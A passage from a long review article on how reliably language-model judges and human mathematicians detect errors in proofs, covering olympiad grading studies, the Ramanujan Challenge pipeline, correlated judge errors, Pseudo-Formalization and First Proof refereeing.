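Some judges detected a fatal flaw and still gave credit. One analysis problem asked for a function that is in *L^p* but in no other *L^q*, which means that the integral of its absolute value to the power *p* is finite, but the integral is infinite for any other power. GPT-5.2 Pro found that the proposed function fails for every *q* below *p*, which is much of what the problem asked for, but still awarded 0.5. It also gave 0.25 and 0.5 to submissions that contained only the problem statement and an error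 message from a failed attempt to generate a proof.

These marks are too low to count as passes, so they don't contribute to the 38%. They are also difficult to interpret because Gonzalez and colleagues first had each judge return only a score, then showed it the score and asked for a justification. GPT-5.2 Pro may have recognised the flaw only while writing the justification, when the mark was already fixed. This procedure encourages post-hoc rationalization, which Naik and colleagues avoided by asking for the analysis before the verdict.

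Judges can also accept a false problem statement, as the provers did in BrokenMath. The set contains an algebra problem whose claim is false. One solver based its proof on the false assertion that the polynomials in *x* and *y* form a principal ideal domain, in which each ideal can be generated by a single element. The polynomials with no constant term form an ideal that needs two generators, such as *x* and *y*. Experts gave this proof 0, but nearly all the judges gave 0.9 to false proofs of the claim. On another problem, a solver correctly refuted one half of a supposed equivalence, and DeepSeek-V3 deducted a quarter of the marks because the task was to prove the equivalence.

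A stricter marking scheme, which penalises using advanced theorems without deriving them, lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's false acceptance rate only from 38.0% to 34.4%. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that better instructions have limited value. However, the experts had graded by the ordinary scheme, so a judge that faithfully followed the stricter one would have disagreed with them more often. The specialised prompts in Naik and colleagues' ensemble, which changed how the model read the proof rather than what it should deduct marks for, also had much larger effects.

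### Errors inserted on purpose

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and inserted errors that should lose a chosen number of points under the marking scheme. This gave them a set of 48 solutions.

Two people graded each solution from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark in 58% of cases and were within one point of each other in 85%. Their *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size in points.

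With ordinary prompting and voting, no model reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education, even when given a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached only 0.53. The reference solution also changed the direction of the mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked more than a point too high with it and about half a point too low without it. The high marks may occur because a doctored copy looks very much like the original, so a judge that compares the two gives it too much credit.

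Ospanov and colleagues propose a grader in which the model writes a defence of each of the eight possible marks, then rates how fair the defences are and returns to the most promising ones over 16 rounds. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the human marks from 0.46 under majority voting to 0.63, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.41 to 0.57. The grader needs a reference solution, so it can't help with a new theorem.

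The team also had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 200 more flawed solutions and trained smaller models on them. Qwen3.5-9B's agreement with the intended marks on such solutions rose from 0.02 to 0.35 with a reference solution, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 without one. The training apparently taught the model to apply a marking scheme but hardly improved its ability to find an error unaided.

### Natural errors compared with inserted ones

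Researchers who insert errors into proofs know where each error is and can put the same kind of error into many proofs. Labels for natural errors depend on a human noticing the fault, so a verifier is penalized for finding a fault that the annotators missed.

Inserted errors may be unlike the ones that models make. Natural errors often occur where the problem is hard, and the verifier may get stuck there too. An inserted error breaks a sound argument, and the arguments used here had been public for a year, so the verifier may already know how they should go. Ospanov and colleagues used logical gaps most often, partly because these are easier to control and to spot. The models' agreement with the intended marks was on average 0.07 lower for errors inserted by people than for those inserted by Claude Opus 4.6.

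The scores don't show which kind of test is harder, because Ospanov and colleagues asked for a mark out of seven, while Pandit and colleagues asked for a yes or no on each step. Natural errors are better for estimating how much a verifier will miss in use. Inserted errors are better for comparing types of fault, but that requires more than these 48 solutions, which include only eight computational slips and six incomplete justifications.

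### Newer models on research problems

In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested three models from the latest generation: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The Ramanujan Challenge invited the public to prove new formulas for constants such as π with the help of AI. The 228 submissions contained 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code.

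To cope with this volume, the organisers built a grading pipeline:

1. Scripts run the Python code and build the Lean code. They record whether it works and whether the Lean code leaves anything unproved.
2. One AI agent summarises the written proof and lists its problems. Another does the same for the code, without seeing the proof.
3. An agent compares the two summaries and lists the conflicts.
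4. A person or a model uses all this material to judge the proof and the code.

The researchers had each model judge 137 submissions with and without the pipeline, at roughly equal cost. Human reviewers had found 54 of the written proofs correct, 30 partial and 53 seriously flawed. Sorani and colleagues report false acceptances as a share of all verdicts, 7.1% without the pipeline and 4.9% with it. The table converts them into shares of the partial and the seriously flawed proofs:

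| Pooled results for the three models | Without pipeline | With pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reviewers on written proofs | 66.2% | 63.3% |
| Correct proofs marked down | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| Partial proofs passed as correct | 26% | 18% |
| Seriously flawed proofs passed as correct | 4% | 3% |
| Agreement with reviewers on code | 54.2% | 63.3% |

For written proofs, the pipeline made the models stricter but not more accurate overall. It made accepted proofs slightly more reliable, reducing the share that were not fully correct from about 20% to 16%. The gain for code was much clearer. Sonnet 5.5 was the best judge of written proofs, agreeing with the reviewers on 73.7% of them without the pipeline.

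These figures depend on a single human verdict for each part of a submission. The reviewers used AI summaries and OpenAI's Codex while grading, so their verdicts aren't independent of AI judgment. An error that both the reviewer and the AI tools missed would count as a correct acceptance.

### What verifiers miss most

The Ramanujan results suggest that verifiers miss gaps in a proof more often than serious errors. The three models passed about 25% of the partial proofs but only 4% of the seriously flawed ones. Different standards may explain part of this gap in pass rates, because the partial category includes proofs that omit something not central to the argument, and a judge could reasonably consider such an omission harmless.

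The examples from olympiad proofs support this. Pandit and colleagues read the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open verifier from ByteDance, and repeatedly found it accepting claims with too little support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials agree at a single point, then assumed their coefficients had to match. (The polynomials *x* and *x*² agree at 1 but are different.) In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left out a case in a proof by cases. Seed-OSS-36B approved both steps. The human annotator of the second solution identified the missing case and also objected that the proof applied a theorem without giving the necessary details.

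A verifier can check a false claim against the written proof, but to notice a missing case it must work out what the proof should contain. It may then fill in the case itself without reporting the gap. Several of the specialised prompts in Naik and colleagues' ensemble address this. One tells the model to write down exactly what the problem requires, then exactly what the proof establishes, and compare the two. Another tells it to list the conditions of each theorem and find where the proof verifies them. Splitting a proof into modules with stated assumptions can make the same comparison possible for much longer arguments.

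## Can checking keep up when an argument runs to thousands of steps?

The solutions in Hard2Verify have about nine steps each, while a long research argument can have thousands. Even a verifier that judged late steps as accurately as early ones would be more likely to make a mistake somewhere in such an argument, because it would have many more steps to check.

### What length does to the numbers

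Suppose an argument has *n* steps and each is wrong with probability *p*. A verifier flags a wrong step with probability *d* and a correct step with probability *f*. On average it misses *np*(1 − *d*) errors and raises *n*(1 − *p*)*f* false alarms. The table uses invented rates of *p* = 1%, *d* = 90% and *f* = 1%. These values of *d* and *f* assume a better verifier than GPT-5, which performed best on Hard2Verify, recognising about 79% of flawed steps and wrongly flagging about 6% of correct ones.

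| | 20 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 0.2 | 20 |
| Errors missed | 0.02 | 2 |
| False alarms | 0.2 | 19.8 |
| Chance of missing at least one error | 2% | 86% |
| Chance that a fully correct argument gets no flags | 82% | 1 in 500 million |

A user can sensibly reject any flagged argument if it has only 20 steps. At 2,000 steps, this would mean rejecting every argument, so someone has to check the flags. There will be about 38, of which 18 are real errors.

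As the author repairs errors, a smaller share of the verifier's flags are genuine. Suppose the author fixes all 18 flagged errors and a fresh verifier with the same rates checks the argument in a second round. Only two errors remain, so it raises about two genuine flags and 20 false ones.

The long argument would be as safe as the short one only if *p*(1 − *d*) fell by a factor of 100. Either a verifier that caught 99.9% of errors or a writer who made one mistake in 10,000 steps would achieve this.

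There is a lot of variation around the averages, because steps depend on each other. Errors cluster where the mathematics is hard, and a verifier that wrongly rejects step 40 may also reject everything that builds on it.

### Three checks and a shared blind spot

Repeating the check can help a great deal if the repetitions are independent. For the 2,000-step argument, three independent checks would give these averages:

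| A step counts as flagged if | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| the only check flags it | 2 | 19.8 |
| any of three checks flags it | 0.02 | 58.8 |
| at least two of three flag it | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| all three flag it | 5.4 | 0.002 |

The "any" rule makes the long argument as safe as the short one was with a single check, but it triples the number of false alarms. The majority rule looks better overall because it reduces both missed errors and false alarms.

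Now suppose 5% of the errors are of a kind that none of the checks can detect, while each check still catches 90% of errors overall. Under the "any" rule, three checks then miss one error on average instead of 0.02, and a hundred checks would also miss one.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much language models share their mistakes when they judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The researchers express this as an effective number of judges:

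*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The overlap in errors stayed almost the same after the researchers adjusted for how weaker models had done on each pair, so it did not come merely from some pairs being hard for everyone.

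Using models from different companies may not help much. In the same study, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, but also between accurate models, which a user would want as verifiers.

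Mixing strong and weak models has a different drawback, because the panel can be less accurate than its best members. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the strong models shared few errors with small open ones, and adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the three best models alone reached 93.3%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that the best single judge outperformed its panel.

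None of these judges was checking proofs, so the correlations are only a rough guide. If two proof verifiers each missed 10% of errors, and their misses had a correlation of 0.56, both would miss the same error 6% of the time (0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9) rather than 1%. In the 2,000-step argument, both would miss an average of 1.2 errors instead of 0.2. The flawed olympiad proof that got full marks in all 24 judgments from Nemotron models shows that proof verifiers do share blind spots.

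### What tests on long traces have measured

The arithmetic above keeps *d* constant, but a verifier may get worse at catching errors as the text grows. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of verifiers on long traces. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, averaging 4,418 tokens and covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces had too many steps for people to mark one by one, so GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, about 16 per trace, and annotators marked the sections that contained errors.

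The best verifier, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the flawed sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were flawed. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, averaged 40.8% overall and 37.6% on mathematics. The best process reward model scored 29.2%. DeepSeek-R1 did about a third worse on its own traces than on the other models' traces. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

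The differences between types of error may last longer. DeepSeek-V3 scored 36% on calculation errors but 23% on strategy errors. A reader can spot a wrong sum on a single line, but must see where the argument is going to recognise a bad strategy.

DeltaBench traces vary widely in length, up to about 12,000 tokens, but the main results compare subjects, error types and models, not lengths. No published study appears to have measured how well verifiers detect errors in ordinary-language arguments of thousands of steps. A clean test would place the same flawed lemma in longer and longer arguments and record how often a verifier finds it.

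*ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that 79.6% of the errors in raw reasoning traces have no connection to the final answer, usually because the model abandons that line of work. If the same share applied to the 2,000-step example, an average of about 0.4 errors, out of the two missed, would be connected to the answer. A written proof has fewer dead ends, so presumably more of its errors affect the result.

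People have trouble with long traces too. Participants in the *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) study said the traces were too long, repetitive and lacked a summary. They struggled to connect premises to conclusions when a model corrected itself or branched off. Some looked at the initial plan, others at the key results.

The first step that looks wrong may also come after the actual mistake, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes. Suppose a trace defines *k* as the number of edges in a graph and 300 steps later uses it as the number of points. A verifier that reads only the later steps may flag a strange formula there, or accept it because it has not seen the definition of *k*.

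### Models recognise their own slips in isolation

One experiment gives a good reason to check steps separately. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs in a simple logical notation that a program can check. They chose problems that automatic provers can solve in fewer than 300 steps. Even strong models made very basic mistakes. GPT-5.2, for instance, inferred B from "A or B".

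The researchers then took one such mistake from each flawed proof by nine leading models, 928 in all, and asked the model that had made it whether the conclusion followed. Every answer was no and included a counterexample. Each model's average difficulty rating for its own mistakes was below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The counterexamples matter because a model could catch every mistake by rejecting every step, but it could not produce a counterexample to a valid step. The models could evidently do the necessary logic but failed to apply it in the middle of a long proof. However, these steps are self-contained, while a step in a research proof may depend on a definition ten pages earlier. Cutting a proof into pieces is therefore useful only if each piece includes everything it depends on.

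### Fixed-size chunks

The simplest way to cut up a proof is by counting lines. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared three methods, all of which reject a proof as soon as any check finds an error:

- A model reads the whole proof several times.
- The system divides the proof into chunks of a fixed number of lines and asks the model to examine each chunk closely.
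- The model reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on down to a minimum size. A proof drops out once a check finds an error, so obvious errors cost little to find.

The halving method worked best. On the 1,000 olympiad proofs in IMO-GradingBench, it raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5 mini caught from about 66% to 82%, using up to seven checks per proof. But it also raised the share of correct proofs that the model rejected from 8% to 15%.

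Majority voting made almost no difference in their tests, although it did well in the table of three checks above, which assumes each check has a 90% chance of catching an error. If each check catches a subtle error only 30% of the time, a majority of three catches it 22% of the time, which is worse than a single check. The "any" rule catches it 66% of the time.

Some of the apparent false alarms pointed to real errors. The researchers reviewed samples of proofs that human graders had passed and the halving method had rejected. In 8 of 10 cases with Gemini 3 Pro and 9 of 20 with GPT-5, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed. With the much smaller Qwen3-30B, however, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The researchers were reviewing their own method, but these results suggest that human labels have become a poor standard for judging the strongest verifiers.

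The "any" rule brings back false alarms when an argument is very long. Halving a 2,000-step proof until each piece has about 16 steps takes 255 checks. If each check had a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to sound text, and the checks were independent, the system would reject 92% of correct proofs. Fixed-size chunks also ignore the structure of the proof. A boundary can separate a claim from its justification, or a lemma from the only step that uses it.

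### How Pseudo-Formalization works

A formal proof avoids this problem because every lemma states exactly what it assumes and what it proves. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to get the same benefit in ordinary mathematical language. Their method has five stages:

1. A language model translates the proof into *modules*. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion.
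2. The model compares the modules with the original proof. If the translation has added, dropped or changed anything, the model must try again. On competition problems it gets three attempts, after which the process continues even if discrepancies remain.
3. The model checks each module separately. It sees the premises and conclusions of any other modules that this one cites, but not their proofs. It takes the cited conclusions as true and checks that the module meets the conditions for using them.
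4. A *calibrator*, which is the same model with different instructions, compares the resulting flags with the original proof. It discards flags that the translation caused and decides how much the others matter.
5. The system repeats the process several times and accepts the proof only if every run does.

The translator must also arrange the modules so that their citations form a *dependency graph* without loops. If Lemma 2 uses Lemma 1, then Lemma 1 can't use Lemma 2, even through a chain of other lemmas. This rules out openly circular arguments and justifies checking each module as if the ones it cites are right. If every module passes and the checks are correct, the whole proof is valid. A second structure records which modules inherit shared assumptions, such as "in this section, let *S* be a vector space".

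The earlier proof that *n*² + *n* is always even treats only even *n*. A faithful translation has a module whose conclusion covers every whole number but whose proof covers only the even ones, and the mismatch is easy to see when the two are side by side. If the translator narrows the conclusion to even *n*, the gap appears instead in the module that cites this result for all *n*, and the check there should find it.

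In one solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, an early step showed that a set *S* can't contain both a number *d* and its negative, −*d*. A later lemma used this as though all the non-zero numbers in *S* had the same sign. That is a much stronger claim, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the original statement but has both signs. Someone reading the full solution may remember only that the earlier result was about signs. The model checking the lemma was given the exact statement and rejected the proof.

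### The theorem on context length

Barkallah and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much text each check requires. Suppose the premises, conclusion and proof in every module are no longer than *L*, and assumptions pass down through at most *D* levels. Checking a proof with *n* modules then takes a number of model calls proportional to *n*, and each call needs a context (the text the model reads and writes) of at most a constant times *L*(*L* + *D* + 1). The context limit does not depend on *n*, whereas a single check of the whole proof must read text that grows with *n*.

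The result matters because language models tend to do worse as their input gets longer, an effect known as context rot. But it depends on several assumptions:

- The proof already has a good translation, with *L* and *D* fixed however long the proof becomes. A theory in which each new definition rests on twenty earlier ones may not divide so neatly.
- The procedure for checking a module takes time proportional to the module's length. The theorem shows that a fixed-size model can carry out that procedure, not that the procedure gives correct verdicts.
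- The theorem counts only the checking of modules. In the actual system, the translator and the calibrator both read the whole proof, so they remain exposed to context rot.

The theorem is therefore a reason to hope that *d* stays constant as an argument grows. Even if it does, the expected number of missed errors, *np*(1 − *d*), rises in proportion to the argument's length.

The module checks on Hard2Verify were short, averaging about 1,700 tokens of input, and didn't grow with the length of the solution. But those solutions had only about ten modules each, too few to tell us much about arguments with thousands of steps.

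Comparing the translation with the original text may be the more serious obstacle for long proofs. On competition problems, the model checks the faithfulness of each module in a separate call and rereads the entire original proof each time. A proof 100 times as long would need about 100 times as many calls, each with about 100 times as much to read, so the total amount of reading would grow about 10,000-fold. For research papers, the model checks the whole translation in a single call, which takes less computation but requires it to keep the entire paper in context.

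### Results on solutions, papers and refereed proofs

The researchers compared Pseudo-Formalization with a direct check, in which the same model reads the original text and lists the errors. They used three collections, two of which they built themselves:

| | Hard2Verify | ArxivMathGradingBench | FirstProofGradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 200 competition solutions | 100 research papers | 16 AI proofs of research problems |
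| Known errors | 780 flawed steps | 109 | 24 |
| Model | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
| To count as found, a flag must | name the right step | point to the right theorem or lemma | describe the same fault |

On Hard2Verify, both methods found about 90% of the flawed steps after eight runs, but Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps.

The researchers searched the preprint server arXiv for papers that authors had revised with a comment admitting a mistake, then gave the verifiers the uncorrected versions. In one case, the author wrote that the proof of Lemma 5 was incorrect, that this affected the main result, and that nobody knew whether that result was true.

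After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors. Pseudo-Formalization missed fewer than the direct check and raised fewer flags that matched no known error. The same model had found about 90% of the errors in competition solutions, but the papers are longer and more advanced, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone.

The test counted a flag as a success if it pointed anywhere inside the faulty theorem or its proof, even at something harmless, so the true miss rate could be higher than 40%. But the list of errors included only known ones, so some of the unmatched flags may have pointed to real errors that had been missed.

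In the third collection, a check must identify why a proof is wrong as well as where. The collection uses AI proofs from the second batch of First Proof, for which mathematicians had written referee reports. The researchers kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and 3 correct. In a single run, Pseudo-Formalization found 66% of the errors and the direct check found 54%, with nearly equal precision (77% and 76%). Further runs raised the share of errors found by Pseudo-Formalization to 71% but hardly changed the share found by the direct check.

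There are 24 errors in total, so the gap in a single run is about three errors. GPT-5.5 also decided which flags matched which errors. The researchers reviewed eight of the matches it had credited to Pseudo-Formalization and disagreed with two. If a quarter of all such matches were wrong, Pseudo-Formalization's score would fall from 66% to about 50%, though the direct check's score would presumably fall too. The result agrees with those on the larger sets but would be weak evidence by itself.

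Pseudo-Formalization is also expensive. A run on a research paper cost about 97 cents, compared with 9 cents for a direct check, so comparing the methods at eight runs each gives Pseudo-Formalization about ten times the budget. Barkallah and colleagues argue that extra runs of the direct check would not close the gap, because they would raise more false alarms as well as find more real errors. Results on the refereed proofs support this, since repeating the direct check found almost nothing new.

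### Modules compared with smaller pieces

The researchers removed parts of their method to test whether the benefit comes from the modules or just from asking about less text at a time. In one variant, the model judged each of the original steps in a separate call, with the whole solution as context. This variant used about as many calls per run as Pseudo-Formalization, but it took six runs, or about 56 calls, to find as many errors as a single direct check. It raised fewer false alarms, however.

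Judging each step without the rest of the solution worked even worse. This is partly because Hard2Verify also marks a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, which a model can't detect if it isn't given the earlier step.

In another variant, the model checked the translated proof as a whole instead of module by module. It still did better than when it checked the original directly. Writing out the premises and conclusions therefore seems to help on its own, and checking the modules one by one helps further.

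These variants differ from the halving method of Huang and colleagues, in which the model examines large and small pieces in turn. Halving has a practical advantage because the model always judges the proof's original wording, which no translator has altered. Modules should work better when a lemma is far from where it is used, as in the IMO example.

### When the translation hides the error

A translator that understands mathematics may silently correct the proof while rewriting it, as the verifiers that Naik and colleagues tested sometimes did while checking. It might add the missing case of odd *n* to the proof about *n*² + *n*. Every module would then be sound even though the original proof still had the gap.

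Barkallah and colleagues anticipated this and told the translator not to "repair, optimize, strengthen, or silently fix" anything. For the refereed proofs, they also told it to write "None" as the proof of any step that the original only asserts. An additional check on those proofs compares the entire translation with the original to find any missing definitions, conditions or attributions.

It is less clear how well these safeguards work. On Hard2Verify, removing the faithfulness check made the results only slightly worse and cut the cost by about a quarter. Perhaps the translator seldom repairs errors, so there is little for the check to catch, or perhaps the check misses most of the repairs. The researchers do not report how often a known error disappeared in translation, which would distinguish the two explanations.

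On competition problems and research papers, the calibrator can report errors in the original that the module checks missed. This seems important, because without the calibrator's judgment the method did worse than a direct check on Hard2Verify. For the refereed proofs, the calibrator is not allowed to report errors in any module that the earlier stage passed.

The refereed proofs also had only one translation each, which the system reused in every run to save money. If that translation repaired an error, every run would miss it, like the 5% of errors that none of the three checks could detect. Making a new translation for each run, as the researchers did on the other two sets, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the same model may make the same repair every time.

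### Faults that no single module contains

Some mistakes can't be found by examining one piece of an argument at a time. Suppose a proof begins with five people at a party who each shake hands with exactly three of the others. Nothing is wrong with the description of any one guest. But the guests' handshake counts add up to 15, and that total should be even because it counts each handshake twice. No such party is possible, so a proof could derive almost anything about it by valid steps.

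Arkoudas and Batzoglou used more elaborate puzzles of this kind, in which every condition looks reasonable and only a count over all of them reveals the contradiction. These puzzles were among the hardest problems in the set, even for models that did well when the contradiction involved only a few neighbouring conditions. The contradictory geometry diagrams in the Euclid study have a similar fault.

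Pseudo-Formalization does check for several faults that span the whole argument. The ban on loops catches explicit circular reasoning, and the top module must show that the parts together imply the theorem. For the refereed proofs, a separate check compares the theorem with the original problem, which should catch a proof that silently solves an easier one. The module checks also compare the definitions in a cited result with those in the module that uses it, so they may detect a change in the meaning of *k*.

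But a module check takes the inherited assumptions as given, and no stage specifically checks whether they can all be true together. For a long argument, it would make sense to add a check that tries to construct an example satisfying all of them. With the five party guests, the attempt would fail and expose the problem before anyone had read the later steps.

Hidden repairs would be less likely if no translation were needed. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write their proofs as modules from the start, and expect writing this way to be much easier than finding the proof. Every premise would then come from the prover, and no translator could fill in a missing case. There would also be no need to compare each module with the whole original, which is the part of the present method where the work grows fastest with length.

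## How well do expert mathematicians find the errors?

Most tests of verifiers treat mathematicians' verdicts as the truth, so the reliability of experts affects almost every figure for models.

First Proof, a benchmark of unpublished research questions, produced three rounds of expert verdicts in 2026. The experts could often explain precisely why a proof failed, but the rounds don't show how many flawed proofs the experts accepted.

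### A proof that OpenAI first believed

The organisers published the first ten problems on 5 February 2026 and their own solutions on 13 February. Anyone could take part, and the organisers did not grade the results. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems just after the deadline. Its chief scientist thought six had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

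OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), posted six days later, reports that the company first thought its attempt at Problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and further analysis by the community.

OpenAI's statement doesn't describe the flaw, and the official commentary discusses other answers to the same problem. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains notes by the problems' authors on trial runs with ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. In those notes, Paul Nelson, who set Problem 2, explains why ChatGPT's best attempt fails. OpenAI's own attempt may have had the same flaw or a different one.

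The problem concerns an integral that combines two functions, *W* and *V*. *V* belongs to a mathematical object π, of which there are infinitely many. Nelson asked whether there is a single *W* that works for every π, meaning that some *V* belonging to that π makes the integral finite and non-zero. Some trial answers chose a different *W* for each π, but that problem is much easier and has a well-known solution.

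ChatGPT's best attempt avoided this mistake. It found a suitable *W* and correctly reduced the problem to showing that a simpler integral is not zero. It then tried to choose *V* so that the quantity inside the integral would be constant wherever it was non-zero, which would prevent any cancellation.

This plan fails even in the simplest case, where the matrices have one row and one column. The integral then becomes what number theorists call a Gauss sum. Apart from a constant factor, one example is

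ζ − ζ² − ζ³ + ζ⁴ = √5,

where ζ is the complex number e^(2πi/5). The total is not zero, but the four terms all differ. No choice of *V* can make them equal, because here *V* can change only by a constant factor.

Nelson therefore knew that some claim about *V* in the proof must be too strong, and he looked for the first such claim. He found it where the model cited a "standard Howe-vector existence result" to claim that *V* could vanish outside a certain set. No such *V* exists, because multiplying a matrix by a non-zero number only multiplies the value of *V* by another non-zero number, so *V* vanishes at both matrices or at neither.

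### Starting from what the proof must contain

Other authors in the first batch also found errors by first seeing that an approach couldn't work, then searching for the line where it failed.

Mohammed Abouzaid had set the problem about smoothing a surface with corners. He knew that the two best trial answers must have a gap because neither discussed whether its local choices were compatible. A careful reading showed that one of the errors came from the claim that the edges and corners have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, which is impossible because an edge ends at a corner.

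Nikhil Srivastava had asked about an inequality for polynomials whose roots are all real. The trial proof never properly used this condition, and the inequality is false for polynomials in general. He could therefore reject the strategy without finding a specific incorrect line, though he also found some.

Shmuel Weinberger's topology problem led to a more tempting mistake, which was applying a rule for finite spaces to infinite ones. If one finite space covers another exactly twice, its Euler characteristic (a number that summarises its shape) is twice the other's. This can fail for infinite spaces, and Weinberger gives an example in which both have Euler characteristic 1.

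*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of two versions of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, made this mistake. An automatic reviewer had called the proof fixable and revised it, but the flaw was still there when human experts read the result. The other version's proof satisfied all the experts who read it.

Working from the top down can be much faster than reading line by line, and it can catch the missing conditions that language models tend to overlook. But these authors had already solved the problems, and some knew of examples that rule out whole classes of argument, advantages that the referee of a new theorem usually lacks.

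### Three approvals, then an even split

Aletheia returned no solution for four of the ten problems. For the other six, most of the experts Google consulted judged its better attempt correct. They were unanimous except on Problem 8, Abouzaid's question about surfaces.

Three outside specialists approved the solution to Problem 8 before the deadline. A mathematician inside Google had reservations, so the team asked for more opinions. Five of the seven experts eventually called the proof correct and two called it incomplete, so the four later opinions apparently split evenly. Approval would have been unanimous if the team had stopped after the first three.

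The seven experts disagreed about how much detail a proof may leave out, not about the mathematics. Feng and colleagues had defined "correct" as publishable after minor revisions. None of the experts reported an error, but most found parts of the argument vague, particularly where the smoothing near the corners has to extend along the edges. Two referees picked at random from the seven would both have approved the proof 48% of the time, so a small panel's verdict on such a proof depends heavily on who is on it.

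Some of the experts had links to Google, and the team chose the preferred solution to each problem after seeing the experts' assessments. The assessments are informative about particular proofs, but they are not a blind test of how well the experts find errors.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

The organisers found some of the first-batch solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. They planned the second batch as a formal benchmark, and *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

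The organisers themselves ran four AI systems on ten new problems, with no human help during the runs. Three of the systems were *harnesses*, meaning software that calls a model many times to divide up the work and check it. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The systems produced 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. A technical fault left one system without an answer to Problem 6.

Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to judge the solutions. The editors replaced the systems' names with those of animals and assigned two or three referees to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. Referees could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification but had to reach their own verdicts. They chose from four ratings:

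- essentially flawless
- minor revisions, for errors that an expert can readily correct
- major revisions, for a flaw that needs significant work
- reject, for a strategy that an expert can't clearly rescue

The distinction between minor and major revisions is similar to one that Google's experts had disagreed about, so the editors gave the referees a practical test. Referees were to ask for minor revisions only if they were confident that a competent mathematician could fix the problem without the correction needing review. They could not rate a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions for poor writing or missing citations alone.

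The editors turned the reports into one decision per solution. The first two ratings count as a pass:

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

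Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Momus ran on a different base model from the others, and its developers reported technical faults that corrupted the run, so its low score is weak evidence about its design.

The editors' summaries describe only two split verdicts. On one solution to Problem 1, one referee chose "flawless" and the other "minor revisions". On one solution to Problem 8, the referees debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions. Neither split affected whether the solution passed. The summaries report agreement on about 22 other solutions. There may be more splits among the remaining 15 or so, because the summaries do not give every referee's rating for them.

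The referees agreed more closely than the graders in the GTBench and USAMO studies, though the scales differ. The four ratings are broad, and the practical test removed one source of disagreement. The referees also worked in the same place and could talk to each other. Nearly half of the solutions were rejected, and it is easy to agree on a clearly hopeless proof.

### Careful where it is easy

The referees repeatedly found proofs that covered routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest one. One solution explained that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. For the hardest step, some proofs gave a phrase such as "standard arguments" or cited a paper that doesn't contain the claimed result.

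Problem 3 gives the clearest example. Suppose several coins each land heads with probability *p* and have weights that add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of *p* for which, whatever the weights, the total weight of the coins that land heads is at least *p* with probability at least *p*.

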